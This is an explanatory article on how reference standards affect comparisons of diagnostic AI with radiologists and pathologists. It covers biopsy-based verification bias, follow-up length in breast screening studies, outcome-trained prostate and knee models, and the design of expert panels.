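Elhakim and colleagues point out that their study could also have overstated the AI's accuracy. Flagging a woman who later developed cancer counted as correct even if the AI had marked the wrong spot or the tumour had not yet formed. In an earlier study of interval cancers that showed at least faint signs on the mammogram, an older version of the AI marked the right place in only 58% of the cancers it flagged.

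The Transpara figures also show how much verification bias could matter. At the threshold in the table, about 9,000 of the AI's recalls counted as false alarms. If just 90 of them were cancers that the first reader had missed and nobody diagnosed during follow-up, the AI's sensitivity would rise from 63.7% to 65.3% and the first reader's would fall to 61.1%. The AI's specificity would barely change from 96.5%, still below the first reader's 97.8%. Undiscovered cancers could therefore plausibly hide an advantage in sensitivity, but they could not account for the AI's extra false alarms.

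### Including women who never had a biopsy

A study limited to biopsied patients also gives a poor estimate of specificity. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, all 90 growths had a pathology report. ChatGPT-4o identified 38 of the 50 benign growths as benign, a specificity of 76%. But doctors had sent all 50 to a pathologist, and the growths they don't send might be easier to recognise as benign.

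In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues dealt with this problem when they tested a Google AI on mammograms from a Chicago hospital. They collected the records of every woman who had a breast biopsy there between 2001 and 2018, and added a random sample of women who had been screened but never biopsied (7,522 out of 143,238). They set aside about a third of the women for testing. After exclusions, the test set contained 3,097 women, of whom 1,511 had had a biopsy and 686 were diagnosed with cancer within 27 months of the mammogram.

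This set contains far too many biopsied women to resemble ordinary screening, so the researchers weighted the cases. The sample included one in 19 of the women who had never had a biopsy, so each of them counted as about 19 women. Adjusting for how the researchers had picked one mammogram per woman raised that weight to 23.61. Biopsied women without cancer received a weight of 0.64, and women with cancer received a weight of 1.

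The weighting resembles the Begg–Greenes correction but solves a different problem. The researchers sampled mammograms from women who had never had a biopsy, and counted these women as cancer-free on the basis of later screening. Weighting restores the right mix of patients, but it can't reveal tumours that nobody has found. McKinney and colleagues recognised that a short follow-up favours radiologists, because radiologists decide who gets a biopsy. They extended the follow-up past the next scheduled screen to catch cancers that the first radiologist had missed.

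The AI beat the hospital's radiologists by 9.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 5.7 points in specificity. Any remaining verification bias would probably favour the radiologists, so it is unlikely to explain the AI's better results. The radiologists could also consult earlier mammograms and the patient's history, while the AI had only the current images and her age. But the data came from one hospital, and nearly all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. The AI did less well on a British test set. Its specificity was 1.2 points higher than the first reader's, but the study showed only that the AI was not much worse than the second reader or the two readers' joint decision.

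### When pathologists disagree

Using a biopsy as the reference standard partly replaces one expert's opinion with another's, because a pathologist still has to judge the tissue, and pathologists often differ. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists, who each read slides from 60 breast biopsies, with the consensus of three experienced colleagues. The pathologists matched the consensus 75% of the time overall. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer.

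These disagreements matter most when a study's definition of cancer depends on distinctions that pathologists dispute. McKinney and colleagues counted ductal carcinoma in situ as cancer and atypical ductal hyperplasia, a form of atypia, as benign, so a pathologist who confused the two would have changed a woman's label. But in the American data, the AI's advantage in sensitivity came mostly from invasive cancers, where pathologists agree most, so their disagreements probably don't explain it.

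Dense tissue that hides a tumour on a mammogram doesn't hide it under a microscope, so the pathologist's mistakes should be largely independent of the AI's and the radiologist's and shouldn't favour either. This is less certain if the pathologist knows what the radiologist suspected and leans towards confirming it.

To show that an AI reads slides better than pathologists do, researchers need a reference standard other than pathologists' judgment, such as a genetic test or the later course of the disease.

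### People whom nobody suspects

Biopsying everyone would remove verification bias, but the procedure can cause pain and complications, and most people screened are healthy. Elhakim and colleagues say it would be unethical and unnecessary to give every screened woman a biopsy and MRI or similar imaging. It may also be impossible, because doctors don't know where to take the sample if no scan shows a lesion.

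Giving the definitive test to only a sample of patients is sometimes acceptable. Naaktgeboren and colleagues describe a study of cervical cancer screening in which a random subset of the women with normal results had a closer examination, with biopsies from randomly chosen spots. The sample has to be large enough to include some missed cases, which can require many biopsies when the disease is rare.

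When only the AI flags a woman's mammogram, its mark gives doctors a reason to investigate and a place to look. They can start with further imaging and do a biopsy only if it shows something suspicious. But this has to happen while the women are being screened, so it isn't possible in a study of archived mammograms. In such a study, researchers usually have to rely on what happened to these women afterwards, as they do in any study for women whom neither the AI nor the radiologist flagged.

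## Waiting for the patient's outcome

If a woman whose mammogram looked normal has a growing tumour, it will probably be found within a few years. She may feel a lump, or a radiologist may spot the tumour at her next screening. Researchers can then check whether the AI or the radiologists had flagged the old mammogram. If her next screening is clear, they count her as cancer-free at the first one.

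This kind of follow-up gives researchers an answer for nearly every woman, including those whom only the AI flagged, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original image. But researchers have to decide how long to wait, and their choice can determine whether the AI or the radiologist appears to perform better.

### How the length of follow-up changes the result

In the earlier example of 100 women with cancer, the radiologist flagged 70 and the AI flagged 80, including 20 whom the radiologist had cleared. Doctors diagnose the radiologist's 70 at once because she recalls them for tests. The other 30 go home. Suppose doctors diagnose six of those 30 within a year (four whom the AI had flagged and two whom neither had) and the other 24 within three years.

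| Follow-up | Cancers diagnosed | Radiologist's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100% | 86% |
| One year | 76 | 92% | 84% |
| Three years | 100 | 70% | 80% |

The radiologist found the same 70 cancers throughout, but her sensitivity falls as doctors diagnose the cancers she missed. The AI's sensitivity exceeds hers once doctors have diagnosed more than 10 of the 20 cancers that only the AI flagged.

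*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in about 46,000 Swedish screening examinations. The study compared three commercial AI systems with the joint decision of the two radiologists who had originally read each mammogram. It used a national register to identify the women who had developed breast cancer, and repeated the comparison with four lengths of follow-up. At a specificity of 93%, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24 months, 54% with 36 months and 33% with 48 months. The radiologists outperformed all three AI systems at 12 and 24 months, but all three systems matched them at 36 months.

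The timing of the next screening probably explains much of this. The Swedish women usually returned after about 24 months, so a 24-month follow-up ends just as radiologists get a second chance to find a tumour. A 36-month follow-up includes most of the tumours they find at that second screening.

Schurz and colleagues conclude that 36 months is the shortest follow-up that doesn't favour the radiologists. The equal scores at 36 months can't prove this on their own, because the AI systems and the radiologists may not be equally good. If the AI systems were worse, a tie would mean that the follow-up favoured them. The screening interval is a better guide. Follow-up should last until almost every woman has had her next screening and any resulting tests, which takes longer in a country that screens every three years than in one that screens every year. Researchers should also set the length in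 advance so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they want.

Short follow-up may also have distorted the wider literature. An earlier review found that 94% of the AI systems it covered were less accurate than radiologists. Schurz and colleagues think a 12-month follow-up probably accounts for that finding. The two Danish studies fit this explanation, since their AIs outperformed the first reader only with longer follow-up.

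### A British study with 39 months of follow-up

The UK invites women for breast screening every three years, so *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) followed women for 39 months, allowing three months for late appointments. The study tested a newer version of the Google AI that McKinney and colleagues had evaluated. Several of the researchers worked for Google. The mammograms came from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. The researchers chose the AI's threshold for each service beforehand, using mammograms from other women.

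The women had 2,001 cancers between them. The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 800 (91.3%) |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 336 | 84 (25.0%) |
| At the next screening (next-round cancers) | 789 | 198 (25.1%) |
| Total | 2,001 | 1,082 (54.1%) |

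The AI's sensitivity was 0.541 and the first reader's was 0.437, so the AI detected about 208 more cancers. Its specificity was lower, at 0.943 against 0.952, so it raised more false alarms, but the difference was well within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance. The AI was also more sensitive than the second reader and the final decision after arbitration, in which further readers decide whether to recall a woman. It performed well at all five services.

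The AI's sensitivity was 0.913 on the screen-detected cancers and 0.541 on all cancers, but it compares less well with the radiologists on the screen-detected set, because their recalls determined which cancers were in it. In a companion study at two of the five services, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), at least one of the two human readers had flagged each of the 352 screen-detected cancers. If two readers had flagged all 876 screen-detected cancers in the larger study and none of the cancers found later, they would have scored 100% on the screen-detected set and 43.8% on the full set.

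Under the narrower standard, the AI's 282 early detections also count as false alarms. They are few compared with the 114,000 women who stayed free of cancer, so the AI's specificity falls only from 0.943 to 0.941.

Warren and colleagues also compared pairs of readers before arbitration. The two human readers between them flagged 15.4% of the interval cancers and 12.8% of the next-round cancers. When the AI replaced the second reader, the pair flagged 32.4% and 34.0%, but also flagged more healthy women.

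The AI did particularly well on women attending for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader. It also found slightly more cancers (10.0 per 1,000 women against 9.2), though that difference could be due to chance. On later visits it found more cancers than the human readers but also recalled more women. The results may differ between first and later visits because only the human readers can consult earlier mammograms, and there are none at a first visit.

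### Cancers that nobody could have seen

Some of the tumours that doctors found two or three years later had not formed at the original screening, or were too small to show, but they still count as missed. The radiologists' 33% in Sweden therefore doesn't mean that they overlook two thirds of visible tumours, and the AI's 54% in Britain doesn't mean that it overlooks almost half.

Counting cancers that were invisible on the scan lowers the sensitivity of both the radiologist and the AI, but does not necessarily change which is higher. If another 40 women in the example developed tumours after their scans, the radiologist's sensitivity would fall from 70% to 50% and the AI's from 80% to 57%.

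More seriously, a reader can get credit for luck. In the British study, the AI flagged 5.7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. At that rate, chance alone would have led it to flag about 64 of the 1,125 women later diagnosed with cancer. It flagged 282 of them, so luck might account for a little under a quarter of those flags.

The position of the AI's marks gives a similar estimate. Among the interval cancers it flagged, the AI marked the correct breast in 88% of cases and the wrong one in 12%. A mark made for an unrelated reason would land on the wrong breast about half the time. This suggests that about 24% of the cancers were flagged by chance, twice the share marked on the wrong breast. The same calculation gives 29% for next-round cancers. These estimates are rough, partly because the AI can mark both breasts.

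However, luck accounts for only about 10 of the roughly 208 later cancers by which the AI led the first reader. The first reader flagged 4.8% of the women who stayed free of cancer, and at that rate would have flagged about 54 later cancers by luck, 10 fewer than the AI would have.

The AI's advantage looks smaller if it must also mark the tumour's location correctly. Specialists at two of the services outlined where each tumour was or later appeared. The AI had marked the right spot in 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged and 53.1% of the next-round cancers it flagged. When Warren and colleagues counted only correctly marked cancers as detected, the AI's sensitivity at those services fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers. A mark in the wrong place could lead doctors to examine healthy tissue and send the woman home without finding the cancer.

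For all cancers at those two services, the AI's sensitivity was 0.61 when it only had to flag a woman who had cancer, and 0.55 when it also had to mark the tumour. If its sensitivity fell by the same proportion across all five services, it would be about 0.49, still above the first reader's 0.437. But the first reader's sensitivity might also fall under the stricter rule, and this can't be checked because the human readers did not mark suspicious spots digitally.

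An AI might also flag future cancers more often than expected by chance without detecting any tumour, if it had learned what kind of breast is likely to develop one. Such forecasting is useful, but it wouldn't show that the radiologist had overlooked anything. The best evidence that the AI detected an early sign of the tumour is a mark on the exact spot where the tumour was later found.

### Women whose outcome is unknown

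Follow-up works only if researchers can trace what happened to the women. Sweden's national register records a woman's cancer even if she has moved. In Britain, Kelly and colleagues found that the screening services' own databases could be missing interval cancers. They added randomly chosen known cases until each service reached its nationally reported rate. Without this correction, they would have undercounted the cancers that human readers missed and made those readers look better.

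The researchers also wanted firm evidence that the other women were cancer-free. They required a clear mammogram at the next screening, except from women aged 68 or over, whom the programme would not normally invite again. If a younger woman hadn't come back, they replaced her with a similar woman who had.

This makes the reference standard more reliable, but it changes who is in the study. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they may have excluded women whose social or economic circumstances kept them from attending regularly. If the AI or the radiologists perform differently on those women, the study couldn't show it.

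### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding such a tumour is known as overdiagnosis. It harms the patient, who goes through unnecessary treatment, but an accuracy study counts it as a success because the pathologist confirms that the tumour is cancer. Follow-up can't reveal the error, because once a surgeon has removed the tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done.

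An AI could therefore beat radiologists on sensitivity by finding more harmless cancers. To check, Kelly and colleagues divided the cancers by risk. The higher-risk group contained all invasive cancers, plus high-grade in situ cancers, which haven't spread but look aggressive under the microscope. The lower-risk group contained the other in situ cancers. The AI's sensitivity for higher-risk cancers was 0.55, compared with the first reader's 0.44. For lower-risk cancers, it was 0.53 compared with 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance.

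The AI's lead thus came mainly from the more dangerous kinds of cancer. This is reassuring, although the higher-risk group includes every invasive cancer, even the slow-growing ones. The interval cancers are stronger evidence, because they are typically found through symptoms, and a tumour that has caused symptoms was not harmless. The AI had flagged a quarter of the women with interval cancers at their original screening.

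A study of archived mammograms can't measure how much overdiagnosis an AI would cause, because it counts only the cancers that doctors eventually found. If the AI flags a harmless tumour that no doctor ever discovered, the study records a false alarm. Overdiagnosis would occur only once doctors investigated the women the AI flagged and diagnosed such tumours.

To measure overdiagnosis, researchers would have to compare women screened for breast cancer with and without AI, as the Swedish MASAI trial does, and follow both groups for years. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the AI group should have more cancers diagnosed at the start and correspondingly fewer later. If the later numbers don't fall, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

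### When treatment changes the outcome

Treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If a pathologist judges a tumour to be dangerous and treatment then cures the patient, the patient's survival counts against the pathologist's judgment. Studies of breast screening mostly avoid this problem because a biopsy confirms the cancer before treatment begins, but it matters more when researchers judge predictions by whether patients die.

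In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021) tested whether an AI's scores or pathologists' grades better predicted which men would die of prostate cancer. Pathologists grade these tumours by their growth patterns, called Gleason patterns, and assign each patient to one of five Grade Groups. The grade helps doctors choose the treatment, but pathologists disagree about it in 30% to 50% of cases, so agreement with a pathologist is a weak test of an AI.

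The study used slides from 2,807 men who had their prostates removed at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Half the men had at least 13 years of follow-up. During follow-up, 657 men died, 134 of them from prostate cancer. The direct comparison covered the 1,517 men whose records included a pathologist's grade, 53 of whom died of the disease.

The main measure was the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two men, the one who died of prostate cancer sooner had the worse score. Guessing would give 0.5. The C-index was 0.87 for the AI and 0.79 for the pathologists' grades. The difference is imprecise because there were so few deaths, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.15. Part of the difference may come from the AI's finer scale, but the AI still reached 0.85 when the researchers sorted its scores into five groups to match the pathologists' scale.

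Pathologists had placed 436 men in the three most serious Grade Groups. The AI put 181 of those men in its two lowest risk groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer.

The researchers studied only men who had had surgery because treatment varies more after a biopsy, when some men have surgery or radiation and others are only monitored. But some of the men in Graz had further treatment after their operation. Their doctors would have based that decision partly on the pathologist's grade and could not have used the AI's score. If the treatment saved men with high grades, it made those grades look too pessimistic. This bias would favour the AI, whereas verification bias in breast screening favours the radiologists.

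To check, Wulczyn and colleagues looked separately at the 1,327 men with no record of further treatment. The AI still did better, with a C-index of 0.85 against 0.77. Treatment is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although some of these men may have been treated elsewhere without the hospital's knowledge.

The study doesn't show that the AI is better than the best pathologists. It compared the AI with routine reports written over many years, during which the grading rules changed. Specialists in prostate cancer also tend to grade more consistently than other pathologists.

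### Training the AI on outcomes

The prostate AI learned to recognise the Gleason patterns from pathologists' labels on 112 million small patches of other patients' slides. Only the last step used patients' outcomes, to fit a statistical model of how the proportions of the patterns related to death from the disease.

So an AI can outperform experts' grades while using categories that experts taught it. A pathologist's attention and standards vary from case to case, whereas the AI applied one standard to every patch on about 30 slides per man and calculated the exact share of each pattern. Random errors in its training labels tend to cancel out over millions of examples, although consistent errors do not. Scoring the AI against another pathologist's grades would not have shown this advantage.

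The last step gave the AI some help that the pathologists didn't have, because the researchers fitted the statistical model to men from the same hospital. They did calculate each man's score with a model fitted only to the other men. The model also used only two inputs, the shares of the two more aggressive patterns, so it could learn little that was peculiar to that hospital. A test at another hospital, with the model already fixed, would be more convincing.

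Later work relies more on outcomes. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* (2024) developed a grading system from data on 2,647 men followed for at least ten years after surgery. The system's four risk groups predicted the course of the disease better than the five Grade Groups. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (2024) argues that AI should learn directly from slides and long-term follow-up, because slides contain biological information that Gleason grades leave out. One model it describes predicted death from prostate cancer with an AUC of 0.77 and distant metastasis within five years with an AUC of 0.83.

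Agreement with experts is still a common test. *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, a July 2026 review, supports automated grading by citing studies in which AI agreed closely with expert pathologists.

An AI can also learn from outcomes to look for something that experts don't grade. Radiologists usually rate arthritis in a knee X-ray on a five-point scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British patients. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, co-led a study that trained an AI to predict the patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's rating. The AI learned from X-rays of 2,877 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and the researchers tested it on another 1,295.

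Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of this racial difference, and the AI's predictions accounted for 43% (Allegretto, 2023, in *SIIM*, reporting on a talk by Obermeyer). This suggests that much of the extra pain came from something in the knee that the standard grade doesn't measure. The AI also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, so it wasn't merely inferring patients' race from the X-ray. It accounted for less of the difference when the researchers removed Black patients from its training data.

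The AI predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did, but the radiologists were grading visible damage to the joint and had not tried to predict pain. Pain also depends on things no X-ray shows, such as stress. The AI explained only 16% of the variation in pain among all patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The result is better evidence that the grading scale is flawed than that the radiologists read the X-rays poorly.

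Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, also trained an AI to predict pain from knee X-rays. It identified extreme pain with an AUC of 0.78. In many cases it correctly predicted severe pain in a knee that a radiologist had graded as normal, or little pain in one graded as badly damaged. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage*, used MRI as the standard and found that AI could infer soft-tissue damage in the knee from ordinary X-rays. This makes it more plausible that an AI trained on pain is detecting physical damage, although they tested a different system.

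Obermeyer said in his talk that machine learning "should do better than humans, not just copy them", but he acknowledged that outcome data is hard to obtain. In another of his projects, regulation and the work of extracting hospital records delayed the data for several years. He co-founded Nightingale Open Science, a non-profit platform that gives researchers access to medical images linked to what later happened to the patients.

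Even with good records, the length of follow-up depends on how quickly the disease develops. The British breast-screening results published in 2026 came mostly from mammograms taken in 2015 and 2016. Developers may replace an AI several times before follow-up shows how good it was. They can run a new version on the same archived images without waiting again, but those images come from older machines and from the patients of a decade ago.

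## Convening an expert panel

Follow-up takes years, and for some conditions, such as dementia and heart failure, no single test can confirm the diagnosis. Researchers who study such conditions often convene a panel of specialists to review each patient's records and decide what the patient had. The researchers then score both the AI and the doctors it is compared with against the panel's decisions.

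A panel's diagnosis is still expert opinion, so it can show that an AI is better than experts only if the panel is more reliable than the experts being tested. Panel members can correct one another's mistakes, and researchers can give them information that the AI and the tested experts didn't have.

### What extra experts can correct

If each expert diagnosed 85% of cases correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of three experts would be right 94% of the time, and a majority vote of five 97%.

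Now suppose that every expert misreads the same 5% of scans, perhaps because dense tissue hides the tumour. If each expert is still right 85% of the time overall, a majority of three would be right in 92% of cases and a majority of five in 94%. No panel of any size could exceed 95% by looking only at the scans. The panel would need evidence besides the scans to give an AI credit for recognising the hidden tumours.

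### Setting up the panel

The first step is to choose the members, who shouldn't include the doctors being compared with the AI. If researchers have no other experts, they can leave each doctor's opinion out of the standard used to judge that doctor. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) was designed to make this kind of comparison, which required three separate diagnoses for every case. Of 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, all three considered the photographs good enough in 318, and the researchers could reconstruct who had said what in only 78 of those. Those 78 were harder than the other 240, judging by the dermatologists' lower confidence.

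Most panels are small. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies. Of those that reported panel size, 75% used three or fewer members. The most common number was two, which leaves no majority when the members disagree. A 2025 successor, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022. In 31% of them, the test being evaluated was software, such as an AI. The most common panel size had risen to three, and 16% of the studies used five or more members. The 2025 review found no good guidance on how many experts a panel needs.

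Next, researchers decide what the panel sees. Ideally, this includes other test results, how the patient responded to treatment and how the illness later progressed. Psychiatrists call one version of this the LEAD method, for "longitudinal, expert, all data". *Symptom checkers*, a paper on apps that suggest what is wrong with a user and how urgently to seek care, recommends that a panel review each user's records after a set period. Researchers would have to contact even the users whom the app had told not to worry. None of the studies in the reviews the paper examined had investigated all of these users or a random sample of them.

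Only 27% of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed gave the panel follow-up information. Nearly all presented the cases as written summaries, which can pass on someone else's interpretation, and only nine included raw results such as the original images. In six studies, the panel knew what the treating doctor had concluded, which would give that doctor an unfair advantage in a comparison with AI.

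### Keeping the AI's answers from the panel

The panel shouldn't see the AI's output. If its members can't decide about 40 scans and adopt the AI's answer for each, the AI will score 100% on those scans even if its answers are wrong. This is incorporation bias, which occurs when the result of the test being evaluated helps form the reference standard.

Bertens and colleagues found that 31% of studies withheld the result of the test under evaluation from the panel. In the successor review, 18% of studies showed the panel that result, and many of these compared a new test with one that doctors already used.

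Showing the panel the AI's output may lead to a more accurate diagnosis if the AI has detected something real. The successor review acknowledges this but advises against showing the output, because researchers can't easily predict whether the extra information will do more good than harm. Two studies in the earlier review compromised by having their panels diagnose each patient first without the test result and then with it, so researchers could see how much the result changed the diagnosis.

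The panel should also not see the answers of the doctors being compared with the AI. Showing it one competitor's answers but not the other's can bias the result. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a blocked or overly open passage between the ear and the throat, showed its panel the results of only one of the tests it was evaluating. This was tympanometry, which measures how the eardrum moves and is already widely used in clinics. Including it was realistic, but may have made it look more accurate than the other tests.

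### Reaching a decision

Each member should record a diagnosis before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise a senior or talkative colleague can sway the others, and researchers can't tell how much the members initially disagreed. The successor review found that 27% of panels discussed every case from the start. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025), a set of 20 reporting standards for expert panels, asks authors to state whether members first judged the cases independently and whether any imbalance of power affected the outcome.

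Researchers should also decide in advance how the panel will resolve disagreements. In a third of the studies in the successor review, members judged each case separately and the researchers combined their answers, usually by a fixed rule such as a majority vote. In 11%, members judged separately and then met to discuss the cases they disagreed on. In 8%, another expert broke ties. In about a fifth, the researchers didn't explain their method clearly enough to classify.

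Some studies dropped the patients on whom the panel disagreed. The successor review strongly advises against this, because these are the hard cases and leaving them out makes the test look more accurate than it is. Dropping them would also remove many of the cases on which an AI might do better than experts.

Finally, a second panel should judge some of the same patients, because a panel whose diagnoses can't be reproduced is a poor standard. The ear study divided six experts into two panels of three and gave 20 patients to both. Bertens and colleagues found that only 21% of the studies they reviewed reported a figure for reproducibility. When Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 papers from 2022 and 2023, more than half still didn't mention reproducibility.

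### Voting or discussion

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) tested which way of settling disagreements gives the most reproducible labels. Two separate panels of three radiologists looked for six abnormalities on 1,100 chest X-rays from Indian hospitals. The radiologists first read each image alone, then discussed disagreements with the rest of their panel anonymously, in writing, online. They resolved 88% of the disagreements within two rounds.

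The table shows how well the two panels agreed under each method. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the labels are unreliable. "Any reader" means one radiologist's positive reading was enough for a positive label.

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
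| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best method for resolving disagreements between radiologists depends on why they disagree. They disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked a subtle break, and those who missed it usually agreed it was there once a colleague pointed it out. A majority vote would have discarded many of these findings, and an AI that found the same fractures would have been marked wrong.

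For fluid in the lungs, the radiologists mostly differed over how much was enough to count, and discussion brought their thresholds closer together. Discussion didn't help with nodules, which are hard to find and to recognise on an X-ray. One panel tended to answer "possibly" where the other said "no", and the researchers counted "possibly" as a yes.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, but they show that the choice of panel matters. Agreement on nodules was only 0.33 to 0.37, so an AI might outperform radiologists when scored against one panel's labels and do worse than them when scored against another's. A CT scan would be a much better standard for nodules than either panel.

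### Keeping the panel's doubts in the score

Voting and discussion both produce a single answer, even if the panel remains unsure. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a way to account for that uncertainty when scoring the AI. They used photographs of skin problems for which several dermatologists had each ranked the most likely of 419 conditions.

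For one photograph, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. But three ranked haemangioma first or joint first, and only two ranked melanoma that high. The usual method gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and so on, then treats the condition with the most points as the only correct answer.

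Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to estimate how plausible each condition was, given the dermatologists' lists. The model produced 1,000 slightly different sets of plausibilities, all consistent with those lists. Haemangioma was the most plausible condition in some sets, and melanoma was in others. An AI's score for the photograph was the percentage of sets in which its three suggestions included the most plausible condition. One AI suggested haemangioma but not melanoma and scored 70%, while another suggested both and scored 100%.

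At least a quarter of the cases had a clearly uncertain top diagnosis. A single AI's overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points, depending on which set of plausibilities the researchers used. The usual method tended to give higher scores and did not show this variation. A two-point lead over dermatologists would therefore be weak evidence on its own that an AI is better. Researchers could score both against each of the 1,000 sets and report how often the AI scored higher.

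The method depends on how much researchers trust the panel, which they have to decide themselves. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels. The method also assumes that the dermatologists' opinions are independent. If they all make the same mistake, the model will assign near certainty to their wrong answer.

When two other dermatologists reviewed some of the least certain cases, they attributed most of the disagreement to missing information, such as an inconclusive photograph, and little of it to mistakes by the panel. More votes on the same photographs would not have settled those cases. Few studies could currently use this kind of scoring, because only about 5% of the studies in the successor review asked panel members how certain they were, and some of these used the answers to exclude patients the panel was unsure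 about.

### When experts reject a correct AI finding

Researchers usually convene a panel because they don't know the truth, so they can't check how often the panel is wrong. Warren and colleagues could, because they knew which women in their British breast-screening study developed cancer within 39 months. They had 22 mammogram readers work in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. In one version of the screening process, the AI replaced the second human reader, and the pairs decided whether to recall women the AI or the first reader had flagged.

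The pairs overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were next-round cancers. If the pairs' decisions had been the reference standard, all 93 recalls would have counted as false alarms.

Most of the AI's advantage would have disappeared with them. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader had together flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, more than twice the share that two human readers flagged. After arbitration, the process with the AI caught 8.8% of the interval cancers and 8.1% of the next-round cancers, compared with 5.9% and 5.5% for the process with two human readers.

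The pairs often had good reason to overrule the AI. The researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these women, only the tumour in 24, and the tumour along with other spots in 20. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another.

The pairs also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, so they were wrong in only about 4% of the cases where they overruled it. Arbitration raised the specificity of the process with the AI from 88.2% to 96.8%.

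An expert panel can be right nearly every time it rejects an AI's finding and still reject most of the cancers that the AI found and earlier readers missed. This can happen because those cancers are rare compared with false alarms and hard for experts to see, which is why the earlier readers missed them.

Treating the pairs' decisions as the truth would also have made the AI look too accurate. The pairs upheld its recall of 817 women who didn't have cancer, and these would have counted as cancers found. The readers weren't necessarily wrong to uphold these recalls, because recalling a woman means only that she needs more tests. A reference panel should instead be asked whether she has cancer.

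Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for the 93 mistakes. Three quarters of the women affected had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all women whose mammograms went to arbitration in the process with the AI. The pairs may have dismissed a suspicious spot because it hadn't changed, or because they knew that the AI didn't look at earlier images. The AI's wrong marks may also have distracted them. It placed an average of 1.27 on these women's mammograms, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

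The readers could also see which marks came from the AI, and 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" it. Incorporation bias can therefore work against an AI as well as for it. A reference panel could avoid much of this bias by judging each marked spot without knowing whether a person or the AI had marked it.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Panels take a lot of expert time, so some studies consult them only when the AI and the expert disagree. If both give the same answer, the researchers assume that it is correct. This is called discrepant analysis. Suppose 100 patients have a disease:

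| Who finds the disease | Patients | How the study decides |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | Counts them as diseased without review |
| AI only | 8 | Asks the panel |
| Expert only | 4 | Asks the panel |
| Neither | 8 | Counts them as healthy without review |

The AI's true sensitivity is 88% and the expert's is 84%. If the panel judges all 12 disagreements correctly, the study will count 92 patients as diseased. The AI found 88 of them, or 95.7%, and the expert found 84, or 91.3%. Both figures are too high because the study doesn't count the eight diseased patients whom both missed. But the comparison is still fair, since the AI did find 88 cases to the expert's 84.

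That fairness depends on the panel. If its members reject half of the AI's eight extra finds, 88 patients will count as diseased. The AI and the expert will each have found 84 of them, so they will tie at 95.5% sensitivity. If the panel rejects six of the eight, the expert will appear better, at 97.7% against the AI's 95.3%.

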